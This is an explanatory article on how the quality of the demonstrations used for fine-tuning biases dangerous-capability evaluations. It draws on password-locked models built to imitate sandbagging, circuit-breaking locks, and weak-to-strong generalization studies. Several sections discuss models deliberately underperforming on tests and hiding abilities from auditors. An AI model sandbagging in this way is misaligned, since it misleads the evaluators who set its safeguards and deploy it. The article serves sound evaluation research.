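# How the strength of the demonstrator biases capability estimates made by fine-tuning

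## What does a score after fine-tuning on demonstrations measure?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) test for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping to build weapons or breaking into computer networks. They use the results to help decide whether to release a model and how closely to guard it. In the simplest test, an evaluator gives the model a prompt, and a person or a program grades the answer. Some evaluators first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on worked examples of the task, so that the result depends less on whether they found a good prompt.

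Each worked example, called a *demonstration*, pairs a prompt with a response to imitate. The *demonstrator* is the person or model that wrote the responses. It could be a human expert, a stronger AI model, a weaker one, or the model under test. The score partly reflects the demonstrator. One who knows more than the model may raise the score by teaching it something it could not do before, while poor demonstrations may lower the score by training the model to answer worse than it can.

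### Why evaluators train a model before they test it

*Elicitation* covers any method meant to make a model show an ability it already has. Careful prompting takes the least effort, but it misses some abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The models presumably knew the same facts however users introduced themselves. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have repeatedly drawn unsuspected abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, says that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

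For dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is usually a worse mistake than one that is too high. An example protocol from METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, bases the recommended level of safeguards on the measured score and on how fast scores are rising. Under such a protocol, a model that scores too low gets weaker safeguards than its abilities call for. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that such an underestimate could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions. If a score is too high, a developer may restrict or delay a harmless model, but can loosen the restrictions later.

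The elicitation guidelines that METR (2024) published alongside that protocol give three reasons to measure a model after some enhancement. First, someone might fine-tune it. The developer may publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model), a thief may steal them, or an employee may alter them. Second, even when the weights are safe, a widely used model has many users trying many prompts, and nobody can predict what the cleverest users will find. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail these particular tests, which is less likely to succeed if the evaluator actively tries to bring the ability out.

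Fine-tuning seems to reveal a model's abilities better than prompting does. *The Elicitation Game* deliberately hid abilities in models and then tried to recover them. Fine-tuning worked best, and putting solved examples in the prompt worked moderately well. But Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a model may fail to generalise from the demonstrations, or may need more of them than the evaluator has. Fine-tuning also doesn't reveal what the model could do with better tools.

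### What supervised fine-tuning does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard way to train a model on demonstrations. The evaluator gathers problems of the same type as those in the test, and the demonstrator answers each one. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before writing each one. The training program can therefore compute how likely the model was to write exactly what the demonstrator wrote. It adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely, then moves on to the next demonstration, often going through the whole set several times. Afterwards, the evaluator grades the model on the test problems, which were not used in training.

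In symbols, with *x* for a prompt, *y* for the demonstrator's response and θ for the weights, training lowers the quantity

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y | x)],

where E stands for the average over the demonstrations. A response to which the model gave a probability of 1% adds about 4.6 to the sum before averaging (using natural logarithms); at 50% it adds only about 0.7. So the training pushes hardest on responses that the model found surprising.

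The formula has no term for whether *y* is correct or where it came from. Training therefore raises the probability of the demonstrator's mistakes as well as its right answers. Li and Liu (2026) note in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the same training objective can fit answers written by people, answers that passed an automatic check, solutions found by search, or text produced by stronger models, and that these sources carry very different information. They argue that any claim about what SFT can or cannot bring out of a model is incomplete until it specifies the source of the demonstrations.

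Human experts are the obvious demonstrators where they exist and have the time. A stronger model is cheaper and can write thousands of responses in a day. A weaker model, perhaps an earlier version of the one under test, may be the only other model available when the developer has nothing better than the model under test. The model under test can also be its own demonstrator. The evaluator samples many of its answers, keeps the ones that pass a correctness check, and trains the model on those (*self-generated demonstrations*). Greenblatt and colleagues used several sources in one study, including GPT-4 for code and mathematics, answer keys for multiple-choice questions, and the much weaker Llama 7B.

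"Strong" and "weak" here describe how well the demonstrator does the task compared with the model under test. The terms are specific to a task, so a chemist may be stronger than a model at diagnosing a failed experiment and weaker at recalling the literature. To know whether a demonstrator is strong or weak, the evaluator would have to know how well the model can do the task, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

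### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

The claim that a model "already has" an ability needs a definition. Greenblatt and colleagues offer one they call informal, because they knew of no rigorous account. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.

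Their example is translating single words from French to English. An evaluator may reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator. If the translations then improve, the model already had the ability and the first prompt failed to bring it out. But if the prompt includes a French–English dictionary, better translations don't show this, because a model that knows no French could look the words up.

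*Latent ability* is the same idea expressed as a score, the best the model could reach with some reasonable prompt. One prompt that works is enough to show that the model has a capability, but even a thousand failures do not show that it lacks the capability, because the next prompt might work. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from an auditor if a reasonable prompt that elicits it exists and the auditor does not know that prompt, even if the developer does.

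Between the extremes, it is less clear what counts as reasonable. Two solved examples in a prompt mostly show the model what format to use, whereas a page of vocabulary supplies some of the French itself. Training on demonstrations raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A few translated words may only show the model which task it faces, but several thousand supply vocabulary as a dictionary would.

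Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the definition also has a gap. It covers abilities that somebody could exploit through prompts or that a misaligned model could use by itself. It leaves out abilities that no prompt brings out but a little fine-tuning would, and anyone who holds the weights could exploit those too.

### One score, two unknown errors

With latent ability as the reference point, the score after training breaks down as follows:

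**fine-tuned score = latent ability + teaching gain − elicitation shortfall**

The *teaching gain* is the part of the fine-tuned score that comes from skill the demonstrations supplied. The *elicitation shortfall* is the part of latent ability that the model still does not show after training. On a test that consists of separate problems, one can read both as counts. Take the problems that the model solves under its best reasonable prompt. Add those it solves only after fine-tuning, subtract those it could solve before and now fails, and the result is the number it solves after fine-tuning. (This ignores luck on individual problems, which a real evaluator would reduce by running the test several times.)

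The equation divides the score into parts but doesn't explain what caused them. If a model solves a problem after fine-tuning on one demonstration but would not have solved it under any reasonable prompt, the solution counts as teaching gain, although most people would hesitate to say that one example taught the whole skill. This follows from defining latent ability by what prompts can elicit. A definition that also allowed light fine-tuning could count such solutions as latent ability, but it would have to specify how much fine-tuning is light.

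To see why the two terms matter, suppose three models each answer 25 of 100 questions about laboratory work correctly when an evaluator only prompts them. The evaluator then fine-tunes each model on demonstrations from a different source, and each scores 50.

| Invented model | Demonstrator | Latent ability | Teaching gain | Elicitation shortfall | Fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weaker model | 70 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
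| B | Human expert | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| C | Mixed sources | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The evaluator sees only the 25 and the 50 from the table. Model A could have answered 70 questions, but it learned to imitate a demonstrator who got many of them wrong. Model B could have answered 30, and the expert's demonstrations taught it the others it got right. If the developer's rule requires extra safeguards at 60, model A scores below the threshold even though its abilities are well above it. If the threshold is 40, model B crosses it only because of what the expert taught it. Model C's score is right only because its two errors happen to cancel.

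More careful grading would not separate latent ability, teaching gain and shortfall, because the score is a single number that depends on all three. Knowing the latent ability would help a good deal, but it would reveal only the difference between the teaching gain and the shortfall. A fine-tuned score 15 points above the latent ability would mean a teaching gain of at least 15 points, and a score 15 points below it would mean a shortfall of at least 15. Model C would still look like a case of perfect elicitation. The latent ability is known only in experiments where researchers build the hidden ability into the model themselves, as with password-locked models.

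The size of the improvement also doesn't show whether fine-tuning elicited an existing ability or taught a new one. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe that a model that has a latent ability and one that lacks it can score the same before training, and that both can become more accurate as the training data grows. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the demonstrations on its way to the final score. Eliciting an existing ability should take few bits, while teaching a new one should take many. This measurement requires a record of the whole training run, which a reported score does not include.

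METR makes the same division by sorting a model's failures. It calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with underlying ability and a small amount of training data would fix it. Examples include refusing on ethical grounds and, for an agent, submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. Demonstrations that fix a refusal are probably shrinking the shortfall, but if they fix a misunderstanding, they may well be teaching the model. The sorting is sensible, but METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and says it has not confirmed by experiment that these categories are natural ones.

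### What the model can do, and what someone could make it do

Whether the teaching gain counts as an error depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between bounding what a human adversary could achieve by modifying or prompting a model and bounding what the model itself might do once it is in use. In an evaluation of what the model itself might do, the evaluator wants to know what it can already do, so a skill learned from the demonstrations inflates the score. Fabien Roger's post *Password-locked models* (2023) argues that fine-tuning in general can give too loose an upper bound on a model's abilities because it can teach new skills. In an evaluation of what an adversary could achieve, a taught skill may belong in the score. If a criminal group could get the weights and hire the same expert, what the expert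 can teach the model is part of the danger.

Skill that a model gains from demonstrations should count toward the capability estimate only if the relevant actor could obtain such demonstrations. One developer states in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that elicitation effort should reflect the resources of the actors in each threat scenario. The assessors ask for specifics, such as the computing power used for fine-tuning. The demonstrator is also a resource. Demonstrations from a national laboratory's specialists would overstate what a lone amateur could do with the model, and demonstrations from a weak model would understate what a well-funded group could do. Whatever the score is meant to measure, the model should not be trained on solutions to the test problems, as METR warns, because the score would then reflect memory of the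 answers.

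## What happened when hidden abilities were recovered with strong and with weak demonstrations?

Because nobody knows an ordinary model's latent ability, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with an ability hidden behind a password. They measured the ability with the password, then tried to recover it by fine-tuning without the password. On most tasks, good demonstrations recovered nearly all of it, often from a handful of examples. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of it, and adding more of them didn't recover the rest.

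### Hiding an ability behind a password

A *password-locked model* does a task well when a particular phrase appears in the prompt and badly when it doesn't. Making one takes two sources of answers, which Greenblatt and colleagues call the strong policy and the weak policy. (A *policy* is anything that produces an answer to a prompt.) The strong policy is usually a capable model and the weak policy a much smaller one. Both answer the same problems. The researchers then fine-tune a model on all the answers, adding the password only to the prompts that go with the strong ones:

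D_lock = {(x, y) : y ∼ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(p + x + p, y) : y ∼ π_strong(x)}

Here *x* is a problem, *y* is an answer, *p* is the password, and π_weak and π_strong are the two policies. The model learns to imitate one policy when the password is present and the other when it is absent. This is a crude stand-in for *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse on a test than it can.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" A model might learn to treat any odd sentence as the password, so the researchers put a wrong password into 80% of the prompts with weak answers. These included remarks about swordfish and the opening moves of a chess game.

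The model's score with the password, its *password score*, serves as the known value of its latent ability. It counts as latent ability because the password contains nothing about coding or mathematics and so can't supply the skill. The score is a minimum, since another prompt might do better, but a much better prompt seems unlikely because the model was trained to perform best on prompts with the password.

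The models under test had about 7 billion weights, which was small even in 2024. Most of the weak policies came from Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. Pythia often made no meaningful attempt at the task without further training, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to imitate the strong policy, which it could only do poorly.

| Task | Model under test | Weak policy (no password) | Strong policy (password) | Strong demonstrations |
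|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | The same DeepSeek model, fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | The same DeepSeek model, with no further training | GPT-4's solutions |
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key | Answer key |
| Code critiques | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | The same DeepSeek model, trained further on critiques | Reference critiques |

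In the code task, the model wrote C++ programs, and the researchers ran them against test cases. They kept only the 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve, so the strong demonstrator was right on nearly all of them. MATH has 12,500 mathematics problems, for which the model wrote out its reasoning. The version of MMLU used here has 15,439 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, which the model answered without writing out any reasoning.

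The researchers used 10% of each set of problems to train the weak policy, 40% to lock the model, 30% for demonstrations and 20% for the final test. The model therefore had to show a recovered ability on problems it had not seen during locking or fine-tuning.

Much of the models' ability was hidden. The locked MATH model solved roughly 3% of the problems without the password and roughly 45% with it. The MMLU scores were about 35% without the password and 60% with it. These figures are estimates read from plot axes.

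To unlock the models on MATH, the researchers put up to ten solved examples in the prompt, tried simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training) and guessed at the password. Only phrases very close to the real password raised the score, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have judged these models to be about as weak as Pythia.

### Recovery from good demonstrations

The researchers fine-tuned the locked models on between 1 and 512 demonstrations, and on about 4,100 for MMLU. A model trained on one demonstration saw it 256, 512 or 1,024 times, while a model trained on 256 or more saw each one between one and four times. For each task and number of demonstrations, they kept the stopping point with the best average test score over three runs. Choosing by test score probably raises the reported scores a little.

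On the tasks that call for long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk by one of the co-authors, Krasheninnikov (2024) says that eight demonstrations recovered most of the performance on MATH. Even eight solutions are too few to teach a model to solve nearly half of a large collection of mathematics problems. The model could already solve them, and the demonstrations only had to show it which of its two ways of answering to use.

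Recovering the hidden ability on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Krasheninnikov explains that each one contains a single letter to imitate, so the model gets about one token of information from it, whereas a written solution has many tokens to learn from. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a single letter is easier to memorise, and memorising the training answers doesn't help on the test.

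With enough strong demonstrations, scores on code, MATH and MMLU came close to the password score. Scores on code critiques, in which the model explains what is wrong with a faulty program, stayed well below it, probably because the model couldn't imitate the reference critiques closely.

### Recovery from Llama 7B's answers

The researchers then trained the locked models on answers from a different demonstrator, Llama 7B, a general-purpose model from 2023. It was better than the policies that the locked models imitated without the password but worse than the strong ones. After this training, the locked models scored higher than Llama 7B but lower, often much lower, than they did with the password. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no percentages in the text, but it reports that demonstrations that are often wrong lead to a lower score however many the evaluator uses.

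An evaluator who didn't know about the password could easily mistake such a result for the model's best performance, though it is also consistent with a model that could do far better. The score rises after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning brought out some hidden ability. It ends above the demonstrator's score, which suggests that the demonstrator wasn't limiting the model. More demonstrations bring no improvement, so the model seems to have reached its limit.

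Llama 7B did worse on these tasks than the locked models did with the password, so its answers probably taught them little or nothing. The gap between the fine-tuned score and the password score is therefore roughly the hidden ability that fine-tuning failed to recover. If the models did learn something from the answers, fine-tuning recovered even less.

The locked models' trouble learning from Llama 7B's answers more likely came from the quality of those answers than from their unfamiliar style. GPT-4's solutions were also written in another model's style, and they worked for a DeepSeek model.

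Greenblatt and colleagues say the result weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The main experiments compare only one strong source with one weaker model on each task, so we can't tell from them how quickly the score falls as the demonstrator gets worse.

### Checks on the lock and the demonstrators

On some tasks, the strong demonstrations came from a different source than the strong policy, so the researchers also tried using the strong policy's own answers as demonstrations. This is the best case for elicitation, because these answers show exactly the behaviour that the password brings out. The scores came very close to the password score on every task. The strong policy's answers worked clearly better than the original demonstrations on critiques, but the two worked about equally well on code,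 MATH and MMLU. So an evaluator doesn't need demonstrations in the model's own style, at least on tasks like those three.

Replacing Pythia with other weak policies, which had 400 million to 7 billion weights, barely changed the number of good demonstrations a model needed. The method also worked without a literal password. In one version, the model solved MATH problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. A few good solutions in Spanish were enough to restore its performance on the Spanish problems.

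Strangely, the score also rose slightly on two of the four tasks when the model was fine-tuned on demonstrations from the weak policy. These should have changed nothing, since the model already imitated that policy without the password. The researchers call this weak sample unlocking and regard it as a spurious effect of the way they built the lock. They tried several ways to get rid of it and found a robust one only for MMLU. There, the strong policy had originally been Mistral-7B's probabilities for each answer, and switching to the answer key made the model much less sensitive to weak samples.

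The researchers conclude that this effect explains only a small part of the improvement from good demonstrations. It was strongest when they trained for four times as long as they did on good demonstrations. It matters more for the Llama 7B results, where there was less improvement to explain. Some of the improvement after training on Llama 7B's answers may have come from disturbing a fragile lock. If so, weak demonstrations would recover even less from an ordinary model, which has no such lock.

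Stopping training early might let an evaluator get more out of weak demonstrations. A model might first learn to use more of its hidden ability and only later pick up the demonstrator's mistakes, in which case its score would peak partway through training. The researchers looked for such a peak on MATH and MMLU with three demonstrators of middling ability, Llama 7B, Pythia-3B and Stable Zephyr 2B. They found only a small one, on MATH with Llama 7B.

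Some models in the same experiment had two passwords, one that made the model imitate the strong policy and one that made it imitate the middling demonstrator. When the researchers fine-tuned these models on the middling demonstrator's answers, the models matched its score faster and more closely than ordinary locked models did. So a model already trained to imitate mediocre answers may learn to reproduce them more readily, which makes the shortfall larger.

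### Why the study says little about inflated scores

The design of the code task makes it hard to see whether GPT-4's demonstrations taught the model anything new, which might appear as a fine-tuned score above the password score. The model had already learned much from GPT-4's solutions before the lock was in place. The researchers sampled ten GPT-4 solutions per problem, removed duplicates, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B-Coder on the rest to make the strong policy. They then trained a fresh copy of the original DeepSeek model to imitate that policy whenever it saw the password. By the time GPT-4 supplied the demonstrations for elicitation, this model had probably already absorbed most of what a few hundred GPT-4 solutions could teach. The researchers also drew the problems for both stages from the same part of the data.

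The password score on code therefore includes skill that came from GPT-4. If a fine-tuned score is close to it, the demonstrations recovered what the model had already learned. This comparison doesn't measure how far the same demonstrations would have raised the original DeepSeek model, which is what matters to an evaluator who hires an expert or uses a stronger model to write demonstrations.

MMLU has a simpler version of the same problem. The strong answers used during locking and the demonstrations used afterwards both came from the answer key, so there was no stronger demonstrator.

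The exception is MATH, where, according to the final version of the paper, the strong policy was DeepSeek-7B-Math with no further training, so GPT-4 had not taught it anything before the lock. If GPT-4's solutions had taught the model much during elicitation, its score should have risen clearly above the password score, but it only came close. Training on the model's own answers, which could hardly have taught it anything new, worked about as well as training on GPT-4's. This is some evidence that up to 512 demonstrations from a stronger model can produce a score with almost no inflation.

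This evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one small model that its developer had already specialised in mathematics. The model may have had little left to learn from a few hundred more solutions. Demonstrations might teach a model more about a laboratory protocol or a method for finding software flaws, where it may lack only a fact or trick that one demonstration can supply. What the model learned from the demonstrations could also have offset a shortfall of similar size.

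A newer experiment on a wider range of models leaves the question just as open. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on grade-school science questions. They compared fine-tuning with a method of their own that edits a model's internal activity directly. They report results as the share of the hidden performance that each method recovered:

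**recovery = (score after elicitation − score without the password) / (password score − score without the password)**

Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden ability. A figure above 100% could mean that fine-tuning taught the model something new, but the highest figure had a spread of 4 points either way, which includes 100%. The models also had little room for a larger gain because they already scored close to perfect with the password. The experiment suggests that fine-tuning on correct answers can recover hidden abilities in models other than the 7-billion-weight ones of 2024. It didn't test weak demonstrators, so the evidence for the Llama 7B result still comes only from the original study.

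### How easy the hidden skill was to find

The models in these experiments had practised the hidden skill thoroughly. For MATH, locking took eight passes through about 5,000 problems, with a new answer from each policy every time, for a total of about 40,000 strong answers and as many weak ones. By the end, the model had thoroughly learned both ways of answering, and one good demonstration was enough to switch it from weak answers to strong ones. Demonstrations from a single subject often unlocked the other subjects too, as one would expect if the model had a general habit of answering badly.

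Greenblatt and colleagues call this a problem of *salience*. Even when a locked model is very unlikely to give a strong answer without the password, that answer may still be easier to elicit than a hidden skill in an ordinary model. The researchers expect that a model could need many more demonstrations if it picked up an ability from scattered passages in its original training data and never used it in the form the test requires. They consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging, where the model presumably knows what a good answer would look like, than about accidental failures of elicitation.

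In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt also point out that password-locked models differ from models that sandbag deliberately. A password-locked model has trained on examples of good performance, whereas a deliberate sandbagger would have to reason its way to good performance or generalise to it from other things it has learned. The sandbagger might also influence how it generalises from the demonstrations, which a password-locked model has no strategy for doing. They still think that about a hundred *optimal* demonstrations would probably recover nearly all of a sandbagging model's ability on a task as narrow as MATH. But they warn that demonstrations good enough, and close enough to how the model would do the task itself, may be very hard to create.

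The researchers used a toy task to test how the history of the lock affects recovery. Small models with 18 million weights received a row of digits and had to apply a series of simple functions to it. The weak policy left out half of the 32 functions. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterwards, as in the main experiments. Others were trained with the lock from the start, and these needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent, though the number was still small. Among the models that acquired the lock later, more training on the lock also made it harder to undo.

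*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports good results from using training to elicit hidden abilities from models based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is ten times the size of the models in the original study. But it similarly warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit abilities from than models that sandbag because of goals they developed in training or reasoning they do on the spot.

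These limits mostly make the results with good demonstrations look too favourable. With weak demonstrations, they could make the shortfall look either too small or too large. Fine-tuning on Llama 7B's answers failed to recover a skill that the model had been trained on thousands of times, so it would seem even less likely to recover an obscure one. But the locked models had also been trained on bad answers thousands of times. An ordinary model hasn't, so it may be worse at imitating a weak demonstrator's mistakes, and its score would then drop less. The study shows clearly that weak demonstrations can leave a large shortfall, but the size of the shortfall in these models is a poor guide to its size in others.

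### A lock that resisted correct answers

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) made the hidden abilities of password-locked models harder to recover by adding *circuit breaking*, a kind of retraining that *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) explains. A language model processes a prompt in a sequence of layers. Circuit breaking changes a band of middle layers so that, whenever the password is missing, each one pushes the model's internal state away from what it would otherwise have been. To recover the hidden ability, a circuit-broken model has to undo this disturbance across the whole band, while an ordinary password-locked model may only need to switch from one way of answering to another.

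According to Le and colleagues' summary, Hofstätter and colleagues found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Le and colleagues don't identify the demonstrator in their summary. The comparison is between elicitation methods, so the success of fine-tuning doesn't show whether weak demonstrations would have worked as well as strong ones.

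Le and colleagues got a much worse result with their own circuit-broken model on multiple-choice science questions, where fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance. The same kind of fine-tuning had recovered at least 90% from their ordinary password-locked models. The circuit-broken model still had the ability, since it scored within 4 percentage points of the original when given the password, and removing the circuit-breaking component restored the ordinary password lock.

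The two findings are hard to compare, because the tasks differed and Le and colleagues had rebuilt the model themselves. Longer or stronger fine-tuning might also have recovered more. But a weak demonstrator is unlikely to explain the low figure, since they fine-tuned on correct answers in their comparison. An evaluator who trains a model on excellent demonstrations and sees little improvement still can't be sure that the ability is missing.

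## Why do weak demonstrations hold a score down, and why can a model still beat its demonstrator?

If supervised fine-tuning worked perfectly, a model trained on a weaker model's answers would get the same score as the weaker model. The password-locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers scored higher than Llama 7B, but still below what they were capable of. They beat it because they copied its answers imperfectly, and some mistakes are harder to copy than others.

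### Where the training objective leads

The loss from the first section, L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y | x)], has a simple minimum. Write q(y | x) for the probability that the demonstrator gives answer *y* to problem *x*. With unlimited demonstrations, the loss splits into two parts, each averaged over the problems:

L(θ) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p_θ)

H(q) measures how unpredictable the demonstrator's answers are, and training the model can't change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrator's. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two match. So the best possible model, by this measure, gives every answer, including the wrong ones, exactly as often as the demonstrator does.

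Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this for data from several experts. The model that minimises the loss learns the average of the experts' answer distributions, and if it samples from that average, it can't score higher than the best expert. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, likewise conclude that, with infinite data, a strong model trained on a weak model's answers should imitate the weak model perfectly and so perform no better.

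Evaluators never reach this limit, because they have a finite number of demonstrations and usually train on them only a few times. But the limit explains why adding weak demonstrations doesn't fix the problem, since they bring the model closer to a copy of the demonstrator.

### Random errors cancel and consistent ones don't

After a model has learned the demonstrator's distribution of answers, evaluators can make it favor its likeliest answer by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it gives other answers. At a temperature of zero, it always gives the likeliest one.

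Suppose a demonstrator answers four-option questions and gets 60% right. Its errors are random, so on any question it picks the right option 60% of the time and each wrong option about 13% of the time. A student that learns these probabilities and samples from them also scores 60%. If the student instead always picks the most likely option, it scores 100%, because the right option is the most likely one on every question.

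Suppose the demonstrator always gets the same 40% of questions wrong, and the student can recognise those questions, perhaps because they all contain the word "not". The student learns to give the wrong answer to them with near certainty, so lowering the temperature doesn't correct its answers.

| Errors of an invented demonstrator that scores 60% | Student samples its answer | Student picks the likeliest answer |
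|---|---|---|
| Random on every question | 60% | 100% |
| Always wrong on a recognisable 20% of questions, randomly wrong a quarter of the time on the rest | 60% | 80% |
| Always wrong on a recognisable 40% of questions | 60% | 60% |

Picking the most likely answer can also lower the score. If the demonstrator gives the right answer to a question 45% of the time and one tempting wrong answer 55% of the time, a student that learns these frequencies and picks the most likely answer will always be wrong on that question.

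The 100% in the table also assumes that the student can learn the demonstrator's probabilities for each question. But the student usually trains on each question once, with one answer, and has to generalise from other questions. It can do that only if it finds something the right answers have in common. A model that has already learned the subject will find this easily, while one that has learned nothing about it may find no pattern.

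Zhang and colleagues tested how sampling temperature affects chess play. They trained small models on human games from a public website, leaving out players above a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the move most of them would choose is often better than any one player's choice. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions where avoiding a blunder mattered a lot.

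A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. As evidence, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the data that included better players.

The chess models had no hidden skill before they were trained on the game records. So an evaluator whose model beats its demonstrator can't conclude that the model already had the extra ability. The model may have learned it from the demonstrations, in which case the improvement is partly teaching gain. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of improvement *skill denoising* and lists skill selection and skill generalization as two other ways a model can outperform its data sources.

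Errors rarely cancel this well when the demonstrator is a single weak model. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that no outside noise corrupts such a model's answers. The model gets certain problems wrong and would get them wrong again. Whether the student copies those errors depends on whether it can tell which problems the weak model gets wrong.

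### How much of the gap a student closes

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

**PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)**

Here *weak* is the demonstrator's score, *student* is the strong model's score after training on the demonstrator's answers, and *ceiling* is the same model's score after training on correct answers instead. If the demonstrator scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling is 90, the student has closed 12 points of a 30-point gap, for a PGR of 0.4. The other 18 points are the elicitation shortfall if the ceiling equals the model's latent ability. The ceiling may be higher than that ability, since training on correct answers can also teach the model something.

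PGR is a share of the gap between the demonstrator's score and the model's ceiling, so a higher PGR doesn't always mean a higher score. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, to train two stronger image models. One reached 60.7%, with a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2% but had a PGR of only 0.42, because its ceiling was much higher.

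In the main experiments, much smaller models supplied the answers on which Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family. Students nearly always beat their demonstrators, but by very different amounts:

- On 22 language tasks with two possible answers, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak demonstrators, and often above 0.5 for the largest students.
- On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the weakest demonstrators and could exceed 0.4 when the demonstrator was nearly as strong as the student. With the same demonstrator, larger students had a lower PGR.
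- On predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

Burns and colleagues couldn't explain why the language tasks went so much better than the preference task. Their figures may not carry over to capability evaluations, because most of these students only had to choose between two labels. Demonstrations in capability evaluations are often long worked solutions, which give a student much more of the demonstrator's behaviour to imitate.

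Newer work has raised the PGR a great deal by using methods other than plain imitation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion weights to train one with 4 billion on a similar preference task. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods, including simple training on the weak model's labels, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Many of the agents' methods relied heavily on information the strong model already seemed to contain, for example by giving less weight to labels that conflicted with its internal representations.

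Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding for the agents' best method. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers. An evaluator who searched for a method this way would risk fitting it to the test, and one with plenty of correct answers to spare could train the model on those instead.

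### Which errors a student copies

Burns and colleagues also compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. In one experiment on science questions, they built weak demonstrators that used only some of the strong model's internal features, so that the student could copy them exactly. The students scored barely higher than these demonstrators. When the researchers instead flipped enough of the correct labels at random to get the same accuracy, the students scored well above the accuracy of the labels.

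A more extreme version added a sentence with the weak model's verdict to every prompt. The student imitated its demonstrator by reading the verdict from the prompt, and the average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks.

Lang and colleagues explain why a student sometimes corrects errors it has been trained to copy. Suppose the demonstrator is a crude rule that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly, mistakes included, but one that represents the meaning of a whole review tends to treat similar reviews alike. If a sarcastic review uses "incredible", this second student can copy the rule's mistake only by also mislabelling many sincere complaints that resemble the review. The rule labels most of those complaints correctly, so copying the mistake would make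 the student fit the training data worse overall.

The proof assumes that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. The first assumption fails when a demonstrator gets a whole region of a subject wrong. For example, a weak model that doesn't understand a laboratory technique may answer every question about it badly, leaving no correctly labelled neighbours to offset the errors.

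This also helps explain why a strong model can be a poor imitator. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the demonstrator's errors less often than smaller students did. They warn that this may not last, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say and so could easily imitate a weak human demonstrator. Results from the locked models with a second password support that warning, since practice at imitating a middling demonstrator made them copy it more closely.

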